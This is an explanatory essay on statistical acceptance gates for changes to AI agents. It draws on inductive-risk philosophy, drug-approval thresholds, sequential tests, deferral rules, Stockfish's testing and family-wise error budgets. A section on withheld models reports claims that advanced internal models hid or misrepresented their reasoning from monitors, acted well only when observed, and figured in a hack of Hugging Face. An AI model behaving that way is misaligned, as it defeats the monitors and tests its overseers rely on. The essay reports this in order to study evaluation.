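Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to the people who use the hypotheses. Suppose a test gives a probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give bad advice to either the doctor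 or the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 has to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

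A gate can't fully follow Jeffrey's advice, because it has to act, and reporting a probability without installing the edit amounts to rejecting the edit. Jeffrey made a similar point about skating on thin ice, where someone who is fairly sure the ice will hold can't arrange to fall only partway in. He also allowed that a scientist could decide separately for each use of a hypothesis, which is closer to what a gate does.

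His advice still applies to the testing before the decision. Suppose two companies use the same agent, one to help children with homework and the other to calculate medicine doses. A single verdict on a prompt edit would probably be wrong for one of them. If the testers report a probability instead, each company can compare it with its own value of L/(G + L). The probability may still need adjusting if the companies' questions differ.

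In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that the consequences of errors matter before anyone reports a probability. Scientists can make mistakes when they choose methods, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. Policymakers rarely see those choices, so they can't correct for them. Douglas's example is laboratory studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in animals. Researchers in such studies trade off false alarms against missed dangers when they choose a significance level, and may do so again when they decide how to classify unclear data.

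Testers make similar choices for a gate when they decide whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as correct and whether to repeat a run that crashed. If they always give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, the reported probability is already too favorable, and choosing the threshold carefully afterward won't fix it. In Douglas's account, values help decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence that a claim is true.

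Isaac Levi took a position between Rudner and Jeffrey in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962). He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses and that some mistakes are more serious than others, but argued that the aims of inquiry itself can determine how serious they are. This view may suit a gate that admits findings to a scientific database, but it is less suitable for one that admits changes to a working system, where a mistake affects users immediately.

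### Drug approval

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the limit would be if it depended on the costs of the two errors.

Their model assumes a 50% chance that a drug has a fixed benefit and a 50% chance that it has no benefit and harmful side effects. The cost of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease, estimated from US health data for 2010. Severity is the number of deaths plus the years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling each condition is, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died from it. The same calculation for harm from medical treatment gives 0.07, which the model uses as the cost per patient of approving a drug that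 doesn't work.

Testing can also harm patients. If the drug is useless, every trial patient who takes it risks side effects. If the drug works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial's size and the approval threshold together to minimize the total expected cost.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
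|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual limit of 2.5% is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for milder ones.

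The L/(G + L) rule helps explain the difference. For pancreatic cancer, L is 0.07 and G is 0.71, so a drug needs only a 9% chance of working, compared with about 58% for prostate cancer. Trial size also matters. With the larger trial used for prostate cancer, the same formula gives a limit of about 5% for pancreatic cancer instead of 27.9%. With the smaller trial used for pancreatic cancer, the limit for prostate cancer would be about 6%. A more severe disease justifies a looser limit at either trial size, but much of the gap in the table comes from testing drugs for severe diseases on fewer patients.

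The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% before the trial instead of 50%, the best limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model counts the full burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a drug that works, but few drugs remove all of it. If a successful drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the required probability for pancreatic cancer would rise from 9% to about 50%. The figures are good evidence that the threshold should vary with the disease, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

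Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual 2.5% limit. A trial with that limit and 90% power would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. A regulator who never discusses the harms of the two errors therefore still acts as if they had weighed them in a particular way, which supports Rudner's argument.

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) would allow this approach. Under it, a trial can count as successful when the probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum is high enough. Companies could set the required probability to match the usual 2.5% error rate, interpret the probability directly, or choose criteria that minimize the expected loss from both kinds of mistake.

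Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to matching the usual error rate. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the results, which a long-run error rate doesn't provide. In the 1,000-candidate example, a threshold of 2 accepts only 2.3% of the useless candidates, but useless candidates make up 36% of those accepted.

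A fixed rule has the practical advantage of being predictable. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that drug companies want predictability because trials are expensive and development can take decades. If regulators renegotiated the costs of the two errors for every drug, companies would find it harder to know what evidence to collect. Regulators could keep most of that predictability by publishing the costs for each disease in advance.

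### Rare catastrophes and irreversible harm

The rule uses a single figure for L, which is an average over everything that could go wrong. A rare disaster can account for most of that average even if it doesn't appear in the records used to estimate it.

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 bad changes each lose as much as one good change gains, and the other one loses 5,000 times as much. The average loss is about six times the gain, so the gate should accept a candidate only if its chance of being good is above about 86%. But a record of 100 bad changes has a 90% chance of including no such large loss. The average loss would then appear equal to the gain, and the gate would accept any candidate more likely to be good than bad. It would accept a candidate with a 70% chance of being good, even though the expected loss is slightly larger than the gain from one good change.

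Hu and Tang's formula has a related weakness. It assumes a bell curve, which makes extreme effects very rare, but in their experiments occasional catastrophic rewrites gave the true effects a long tail on the harmful side.

Ordinary testing provides little information about such rare events. If none occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on their probability is roughly 3/n. Forty clean trials are consistent with a disaster rate as high as about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and these have to be run under conditions similar to those in which the disaster would happen.

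L also depends on whether the operators can undo the change. If they can restore the old version, L is limited to the harm done before they notice the problem. If they can't, L has to include everything the system would have been worth in the future, and even a correct expected value can be a poor guide for someone who has only one system. Suppose each accepted change has a 99% chance of making a system 10% more valuable and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each change raises the expected value by 8.9%, so the rule always accepts. After 500 changes, the system has a 99.3% chance of having been destroyed. The expected value stays high only because the system would be enormously valuable in the few cases where it survives.

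This is the main argument for a fixed limit on risk. Under such a limit, the gate rejects any candidate whose chance of causing a catastrophe is too high, however large the expected gain. Cheng and colleagues use a simple version. Their gate requires evidence of improvement, and it also rejects an instruction if any of the gate's private tests or consistency checks finds an unsafe program. They found that more permissive gates can have higher average performance but allow immediate losses. A fixed limit also prevents an inflated estimate of G from justifying an exception.

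The extreme form of this caution is the minimax rule, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If the incumbent is safe and all changes carry some risk, the rule rejects them all. Jeffrey objected that using minimax means acting as if the world were out to get us. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right but said nobody had explained when.

People who prefer to weigh the losses from both errors can point out that rejection can also be irreversible. A patient with pancreatic cancer may die before the next trial ends, and attackers may break into a server while a gate holds back the security patch. A limit that applies only to accepted changes ignores these losses. Weighing losses can also produce a very strict threshold. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a good change does good, a candidate needs a probability of being good above 99.9999%,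 which no test on 40 questions can establish.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and that choice is itself a judgment about how serious each error would be. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic bomb test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had chosen that probability, if they chose one at all, instead of a higher one.

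When only the change could cause irreversible harm, a gate can first reject candidates whose risk of that harm is above a set limit, then apply the L/(G + L) rule to the rest. Showing that a candidate is within the limit takes separate evidence, such as restrictions on what it can access, because a high average score gives almost no information about rare disasters. When keeping the incumbent could also cause irreversible harm, the gate has to compare the two risks directly instead of only limiting the risk from the change.

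## Gathering more evidence, deferring and rejecting

A gate with two verdicts treats a candidate that just missed the threshold the same as one that failed badly. Deferral is a third option, in which the gate gives no verdict while someone collects more evidence or an expert takes over the decision. The incumbent stays in place in the meantime. When a gate has only two verdicts and the evidence is fixed, making it stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A gate that can defer can reduce both, but deferring uses more test questions and reviewers' time and delays the decision.

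### Two boundaries instead of one threshold

Abraham Wald developed the standard method for gathering evidence in stages during the Second World War, for quality control in manufacturing, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test compares two hypotheses, such as "this edit does nothing" and "this edit is an improvement of a stated size". It keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1 and changes with every result. The gate accepts the candidate if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and keeps testing in between. Wald's approximate boundaries are:

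upper = (1 − β) / α

lower = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the chance of accepting a candidate that does nothing, and β is the chance of rejecting an improvement of the stated size.

| α and β | Accept at | Reject at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 19 | 1/19 |
| 1% each | 99 | 1/99 |

The upper boundary works because any record that reaches 19 is at least 19 times as probable for an improvement as for a useless edit. Improvements end there 95% of the time, so useless edits can end there at most 95%/19, or 5%, of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

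In the prompt-edit example, only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong count as evidence. Suppose a useless edit wins 50% of these comparisons and a real improvement wins 75%. Each win then multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.50, or 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. With 5% error rates, the gate accepts an edit after eight straight wins and rejects it after five straight losses.

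If either hypothesis is exactly true, this test needs a little over 20 decisive comparisons on average, while a test with a fixed number of comparisons needs about 40 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average in those two cases. But when only eight questions in 40 are decisive, 20 decisive comparisons take about 100 questions, so a gate with 40 questions will often run out of them before the test reaches either boundary.

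### Which cases to pass on

A gate that can't run more tests can sometimes hand the decision to a person. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) studies this choice for machines that read printed characters. Chow's "reject" means declining to name the character, which corresponds to deferral here.

If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a candidate carry the same loss, and deferring carries a fraction t of that loss, Chow's rule is to decide only when the more probable verdict has a probability of at least 1 − t. When t is 0.1, the gate accepts candidates that are at least 90% likely to be good, rejects those that are at most 10% likely to be good, and defers the rest.

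When the two kinds of error are not equally harmful, let L be the loss from accepting a bad change, G the gain from accepting a good one, and d the loss from deferring, including any delay. Suppose also that the reviewer always decides correctly. The gate should accept when the probability that the change is good is above 1 − d/L, reject when it is below d/G, and defer in between. For example, if L is nine times G and d is a tenth of G, the limits are about 98.9% and 10%. Without deferral, the gate would accept above 90%. Deferral stops being worthwhile once d reaches GL/(G + L), because both limits then equal the threshold the gate would use without deferral.

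Applying Chow's rule to the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are improvements, gives these results:

| Cost of deferral relative to an error | Accepted | Rejected | Share decided | Errors among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 61 | 939 | 100% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 11 | 784 | 79% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 3 | 615 | 62% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 321 | 32% | 5.9% |

The last two columns show how error changes with the share of cases decided. The first deferrals help most because they remove cases where the gate is barely better than chance. Chow showed that the benefit of further deferrals falls in proportion to t. At the 30% setting, deferring ten more candidates prevents about three errors, and at the 10% setting it prevents about one.

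At the 10% setting, the gate's low error rate on the cases it decides can mislead, because the gate accepts almost nothing. The evidence is good enough to rule out some useless candidates but too weak to confirm the good ones. An error rate for decided cases should therefore be reported with the share of cases decided, and preferably the number of acceptances too.

### A gate that bets on each question

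PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn built for prompt edits, gathers evidence one question at a time by treating the test as a betting game. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate in each comparison. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α. That threshold is 20 for α = 0.05, which takes eight straight wins from the start (1.5⁸ is 25.6), and 100 for α = 0.01, which takes twelve.

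If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the average stake never rises above 1. At any given point, the chance that the stake is 20 or more is therefore at most 5%, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. This makes the stake an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the gate can check after every question while keeping the 5% limit. By contrast, someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every question and stops at the first P value below 0.05 will accept candidates that are no better than the incumbent far more than 5% of the time.

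The guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a long run of useless candidates can still produce several false acceptances.

These are the same multipliers as in the Wald test above, so PACE in effect looks for edits that win 75% of decisive comparisons. It has no lower boundary. If the questions run out first, it rejects the candidate.

The size of the bet determines which improvements the gate can find. If a candidate wins a share p of decisive comparisons, the logarithm of the stake changes on average by

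p × ln(1.5) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5)

per comparison. This is positive only when p is above about 63%. Below that, the losing bets cost more than the winning ones bring in, and the stake tends to shrink even though the candidate is better. The earlier record of five wins and three losses, a gain of five points on 40 questions, leaves a stake of 0.95.

An edit that improves the system and wins 60% of decisive comparisons will usually fail the gate. When only eight questions are decisive, the edit has to win all of them, which happens 1.7% of the time. Even an edit that wins 75% passes only 10% of the time. With unlimited questions, the 60% edit would still have slightly less than an even chance of ever passing, and would depend on a lucky run early on.

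A smaller bet can detect smaller improvements but takes longer. Betting a fifth of the stake lowers the break-even win rate from 63% to 55%, but the fastest possible acceptance takes 17 straight wins instead of eight. An edit that wins 60% of the time would need roughly 150 decisive comparisons, or about 750 questions if one in five is decisive.

### What PACE did in experiments

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using the 40 gate questions and 120 separate checking questions described earlier. In the first experiment, the agent's prompt contained one deliberately harmful instruction. Deleting it was known to be a large improvement, and the proposer's other edits served as noise. This experiment left out the smallest agent, which couldn't solve the problems even without the harmful instruction. In the second experiment, the prompt had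 no harmful instruction and the agents' answers were partly random, so a gate could easily accept an edit that had scored well only by luck.

| Experiment | Agent size | Edits accepted per run, greedy | Edits accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, greedy | Change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Planted improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
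| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| No large improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No large improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the planted improvement, the check labeled 42% of greedy acceptance's edits false and 33% harmful for the smaller agent, and 30% and 10% for the larger. PACE accepted the planted improvement and nothing else in all five runs with each agent. With the smaller agent, it also used about 18% fewer test questions because it stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. PACE's 20-point advantage with the larger agent is less certain, because greedy acceptance did badly in some runs and well in others. ZayxShawn considers the gap within the noise for five runs.

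Neither experiment is a hard test of the gate's power to detect improvements. In the first, the gain of 57 points on 40 questions means about 23 more wins than losses. Almost any sensible test would detect that, and a paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well. In the second, a gate that rejected everything would have matched PACE. The results are good evidence that greedy acceptance lets in many useless edits, but they show little about how many ordinary improvements PACE would miss.

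A milder version of the first experiment is more informative. ZayxShawn replaced the harmful instruction with one that only discouraged reasoning, which left a smaller improvement to find. PACE raised accuracy by 14 percentage points with no false acceptances. Greedy acceptance raised it by 18 points, even though 17% of its accepted edits were harmful. ZayxShawn advises against PACE where improvements are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change. Hu and Tang found that a stricter gate did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, which is another reason for caution.

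### A sequential gate in daily use

The open-source chess engine Stockfish uses a sequential gate for nearly every change to how it plays. A testing system called Fishtest, which runs on volunteers' computers, plays the changed program against the current one until the result is clear. Stockfish's contributor guide, *Creating my first test*, describes two stages. In the first, each side has 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A patch that passes goes on to a second stage, with games six times as long. A patch that passes both still needs human review, and according to the guide, complicated patches must bring a large benefit.

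Fishtest measures gains in a form of Elo, the rating scale for chess players. On the ordinary scale, a 2-point lead means an expected score of about 50.3%. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest uses "normalized" Elo so that a test's expected length doesn't depend on the share of draws or the opening positions. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the short test compares a gain of 0 with a gain of 2, and the long test compares 0.5 with 2.5. Both stop when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 or 1/19 (a logarithm of 2.94 or −2.94), which are Wald's boundaries for 5% error rates.

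These bounds determine how often a patch should pass. The figures below come from Wald's approximations, assuming the patch has the same normalized gain at both speeds.

| True gain in normalized Elo | Average games in the short test | Chance of passing the short test | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 260,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 160,000 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 88,000 | 99.7% | 98.5% |

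Actual tests vary widely around these averages. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a patch that passed after 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones. The patch won 23,291 of the short games and lost 22,895. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records a patch that made the program slightly faster and needed 480,448 short games.

The guide also gives pass rates for patches that only make the program faster. A patch has an even chance of passing the short test with a speedup of about 0.25%, and the long test with about 0.7%. A 1% speedup passes 85% of the time. These figures probably predate the current bounds, so the pass rates may now be lower.

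Simplifications face a looser test, which compares a loss of 1.75 with a gain of 0.25. Shorter, clearer code is a benefit in itself, so testing only has to show that the patch does little or no harm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records that a simpler version of one formula passed the short test in February 2026 after 517,472 games, although it lost 304 more games than it won. The patch would have failed under the standard bounds with that record. Developers need approval to use the looser bounds for other kinds of patch, since many would otherwise prefer the easier test.

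This gate suits Stockfish because each game takes little compute, the score measures what the developers mostly care about, and the old version keeps working during a test. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, so a strict gate has not stopped the program from improving. That figure doesn't show whether a looser gate would have led to a larger gain.

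### Shown to be harmful, or not shown to be good

A gate may reject a candidate because the evidence shows that it does harm, or because the evidence is too weak to show an improvement. The system keeps running its current version in both cases, but a candidate rejected for weak evidence may deserve another test.

In the prompt example, reaching Wald's lower boundary is evidence that the edit doesn't win 75% of decisive comparisons. It doesn't prove harm, because the edit could still be neutral or slightly useful. PACE could test for harm with a second stake, bet on the incumbent. If that stake reached 20, the gate would have good evidence that the candidate was worse. Five wins and three losses leave the first stake at 0.95 and the second at 0.11, which isn't good evidence that the candidate is better or that it is worse.

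Fishtest marks a failed patch in yellow if it won more games than it lost. Developers may test a combination of two small patches that each nearly passed. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* limits these combinations to two patches and suggests at most four or five tries per idea, because every retry gives a useless patch another chance to pass by luck.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a gate with "inconclusive" as a separate verdict. The gate accepts a change only if a cautious estimate of its gain is above a set minimum and the agent's protected abilities have not dropped too far. It rejects a change that breaks a fixed rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent can use, or one that the evidence shows falls short of the acceptance requirements. Everything else is inconclusive. The operators record the verdict for each change,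 and they can collect more data only if they planned to in advance or if the test stays valid under repeated checking.

Lonkar's simulations suggest that the inconclusive group can contain many good candidates. Each good candidate raised the score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very large gain. With 5,000 comparisons to measure the gain and 5,000 to check the scorer, the gate still accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates, depending on how much the scorer favored them. With 20,000 of each, it accepted 100%. It never accepted a harmful candidate. The gate's error limits are much more demanding than limits for a known pattern of scores because they have to hold for almost any pattern.

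*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues, 2019) describes "Seldonian" machine learning algorithms, which can return a similar verdict. The user defines an unwanted behavior and sets a limit, δ, on the chance that the algorithm returns a solution with that behavior. The algorithm typically uses part of the data to choose a candidate solution and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

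One of the paper's examples concerns insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm searches for a better way to calculate the dose, and it returns a new method only if the data give enough confidence that the method won't make dangerously low blood sugar more common. Otherwise it returns "No solution found", and the patient stays on the existing method. That answer may mean that there was too little data or that no method could meet the requirement, and the output doesn't show which. The guarantee counts the answer as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it meets the guarantee but is as useless as the gate that rejects everything.

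The philosopher Jane Friedman draws a related distinction in *Suspended Judgment* (2013), arguing that suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief. Someone who has never wondered whether a distant star has planets has no belief either way, but hasn't suspended judgment. *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), also by Friedman, ties suspension to inquiry, so that a person who suspends judgment on a question still treats it as open. Michal Masny disputes that link in *Friedman on Suspended Judgment* (2020). It does seem possible to suspend judgment on a question without trying to answer it when nobody could, as with whether the number of grains of sand on Earth is even.

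Friedman's account fits deferral better than it fits uncertainty in general. The incumbent keeps running whether a candidate is untested or deferred, but people who defer a candidate should have some way to decide whether to accept it. If they haven't planned a test or named a reviewer, they have in effect rejected the candidate without recording it.

### What deferral costs

The most obvious drawback of deferring a change is delay. If the change would be useful for 20 weeks before another version replaced it, deferring it for four weeks loses a fifth of its value. The expected loss is that amount times the probability that the change is good, so delay matters most for promising candidates.

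Deferral also takes up reviewers' time. In the 1,000-candidate example, Chow's rule sends about 680 candidates to reviewers when a deferral is treated as a tenth as bad as an error. At 15 minutes each, that is 170 hours of work. If reviewers can't keep up, each new case lengthens the wait for the others, so deferring a case does more harm as the number deferred grows. The gate should then decide more cases itself, even though it will make more mistakes.

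Chow's rule as described above assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer judges 80% of good candidates and 80% of bad ones correctly, and that L equals G. For a candidate with a 30% chance of being good, a perfect reviewer would be worth 0.3G and this one is worth 0.1G. For a candidate with a 20% chance, this reviewer is worth nothing, because the expected loss from approving bad candidates cancels the expected gain from approving good ones. A human reviewer can therefore add cost and delay without improving decisions.

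The incumbent may itself be doing harm. The analysis so far has assigned a value of zero to keeping it, which makes sense if it works acceptably but less sense if it leaks private data. Each day of deferral then adds to the damage, and whatever the candidate would have prevented counts against waiting. The Seldonian guarantee has the same gap, since "no solution found" is only as safe as whatever the patient or user falls back on. If both versions look dangerous, the operators may do better to switch off the faulty feature than to choose between them.

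A limited release is sometimes a good compromise. In Lonkar's scheme, a change that has passed the tests runs first on a small share of the work or with restricted permissions, under rules for when to stop. This produces evidence from real use while limiting the damage. It works well for an agent that summarizes documents and less well for one that sends payments, because restoring the old version doesn't reverse payments already sent.

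### AI models held back from release

AI companies now face this choice with their most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. According to the sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

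OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

Anthropic's point shows how a withheld model can differ from the deferred candidates in the earlier examples, which do nothing until the gate accepts them. If staff use the model inside the company, it has already passed a gate for internal use, though not the one for release. Internal use can bring some of the benefits early. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But unreleased models were also responsible for some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.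 Internal use therefore needs its own threshold, with its own estimate of the harm.

More time helps only if the tests can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or explain it misleadingly, and monitors rely on that reasoning to catch dangerous behavior. If a model behaves well only when observed, repeating the same test a thousand times measures its observed behavior more precisely but doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. Wald's test would still eventually reach a boundary, possibly the wrong one.

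The report relies on unnamed employees and doesn't describe how either company weighs the evidence for a particular model. Some of the debate is about whether to build the next model, which is decided before there is a candidate to test. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow for more security.

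## Sharing one error budget across many decisions

Even a gate that accepts only 5% of useless candidates is likely to accept some of them over many decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among n useless candidates is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten candidates, just over half for 14, and 99.4% for 100. A run with 400 useless candidates will contain 20 false acceptances on average, and an agent that proposes a change to itself every five minutes proposes 400 in about 33 hours.

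PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it allows this. A guarantee for the whole run requires an error budget, a total error allowance that all the decisions share.

### What a gate can promise

A per-decision limit caps the chance of accepting any given useless candidate. A limit on the family-wise error rate caps the chance of even one false acceptance in the run. A limit on the false discovery rate caps the expected share of acceptances that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no acceptances. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) credits the false discovery rate to the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg.

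Suppose a run has 200 candidates. Forty are improvements with a true gain of two standard errors, and the other 160 have no effect. In the table, each limit is 5% and the same threshold applies to every candidate.

| What the 5% limits | Score threshold | Improvements accepted | Others accepted | Chance of any false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | 1.64 | 26 | 8 | over 99.9% |
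| False share of acceptances | 2.75 | 9 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Any false acceptance in the run | 3.48 | 3 | 0.04 | 4% |

With the per-decision limit, about a quarter of the accepted candidates are useless. The family-wise limit removes nearly all of these but also loses 23 of the 26 improvements. The false-share limit falls in between.

If no candidate is an improvement, a limit on the false share of acceptances is as strict as a family-wise limit, because a single acceptance makes the false share 100%. The limit becomes more lenient as real improvements accumulate. With 1,000 acceptances, 50 can be false under a 5% limit. The limit applies to the average over possible runs, so the false share in a particular run can be much higher.

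According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), clinical trials that aim for definitive results typically limit the family-wise error rate, while genomics and brain imaging mostly limit the false discovery rate. A false lead in genomics wastes some laboratory time, but a useless drug that passes its final trial goes to patients.

A gate may not need to be stricter when it makes more decisions. The earlier rule, L/(G + L), doesn't depend on the number of other candidates. If losses add up, there is no reason to set a higher standard for each of a thousand candidates than for one, unless a smaller share of the larger group is good. A family-wise limit makes more sense when the first bad change could ruin everything that follows, for example by leaking the system's passwords. It also protects people who don't know how many of the candidates are good.

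### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues designed a gate with a family-wise limit and called it the Statistical Gödel Machine, after a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful. They first posted the method in October 2025. In the revised text, they present it as a combination of known statistical tools and credit earlier work on updates to medical software.

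Before test k, the gate sets a level α_k, the highest chance it will allow of accepting the candidate if it is useless. This limit has to hold given everything that has happened so far, including how the proposer reacted to earlier results. By the theorem, if all the levels add up to no more than δ, the chance of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ.

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Test k has at most an α_k chance of a false acceptance, so the chance of a false acceptance anywhere in the run is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, because overlap between the events only makes the sum an overestimate.

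For a run with no fixed end, the levels have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. One choice is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The kth level equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so when we add the levels, everything cancels except the first and last terms. The first n levels add up to δ × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never reaches δ. With δ at 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

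If the operators know in advance how many tests they will run, they can divide the budget equally instead. With 40 tests, each gets 0.125%, which is stricter than the shrinking schedule for the first five tests and more lenient after that. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) introduces more powerful ways to divide the budget, some of which need extra assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

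The guarantee also requires that a failed or interrupted test still use up its share of the error budget, and that restarting the program not reset the count. The candidate must have no access to the gate's code, its test data or the record of the budget. If the score keeps the same meaning and the system changes only through the gate, Wu and colleagues' theorem also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never gets worse on that score.

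Each test must also be valid when it is run, which is harder to ensure as conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods for medical software keep errors under control only if the distribution of patients' data stays the same throughout. A self-modifying agent can cause such a shift itself, because changing how it works may change the situations it meets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for this, but leaves open whether the guarantee still holds.

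Sengupta also accepts that such a gate may reject changes indefinitely. To limit the loss, the design keeps the best solution found so far, even when the gate rejects the change to the agent that produced it. Sengupta left the gate out of the main coding experiments because it took too long to run.

### How the budget reduces power

Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would accept a real but modest improvement at different points in a run. Each observation is either a win or a loss for the candidate, and the candidate wins 55% of the time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, that is an average gain of 0.10. The gate can use at most 512 observations per test.

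| Test | Level | Power of the gate's test | Highest power any test could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a 5% per-decision limit | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. At the tenth test, no method using the same 512 observations could accept this improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

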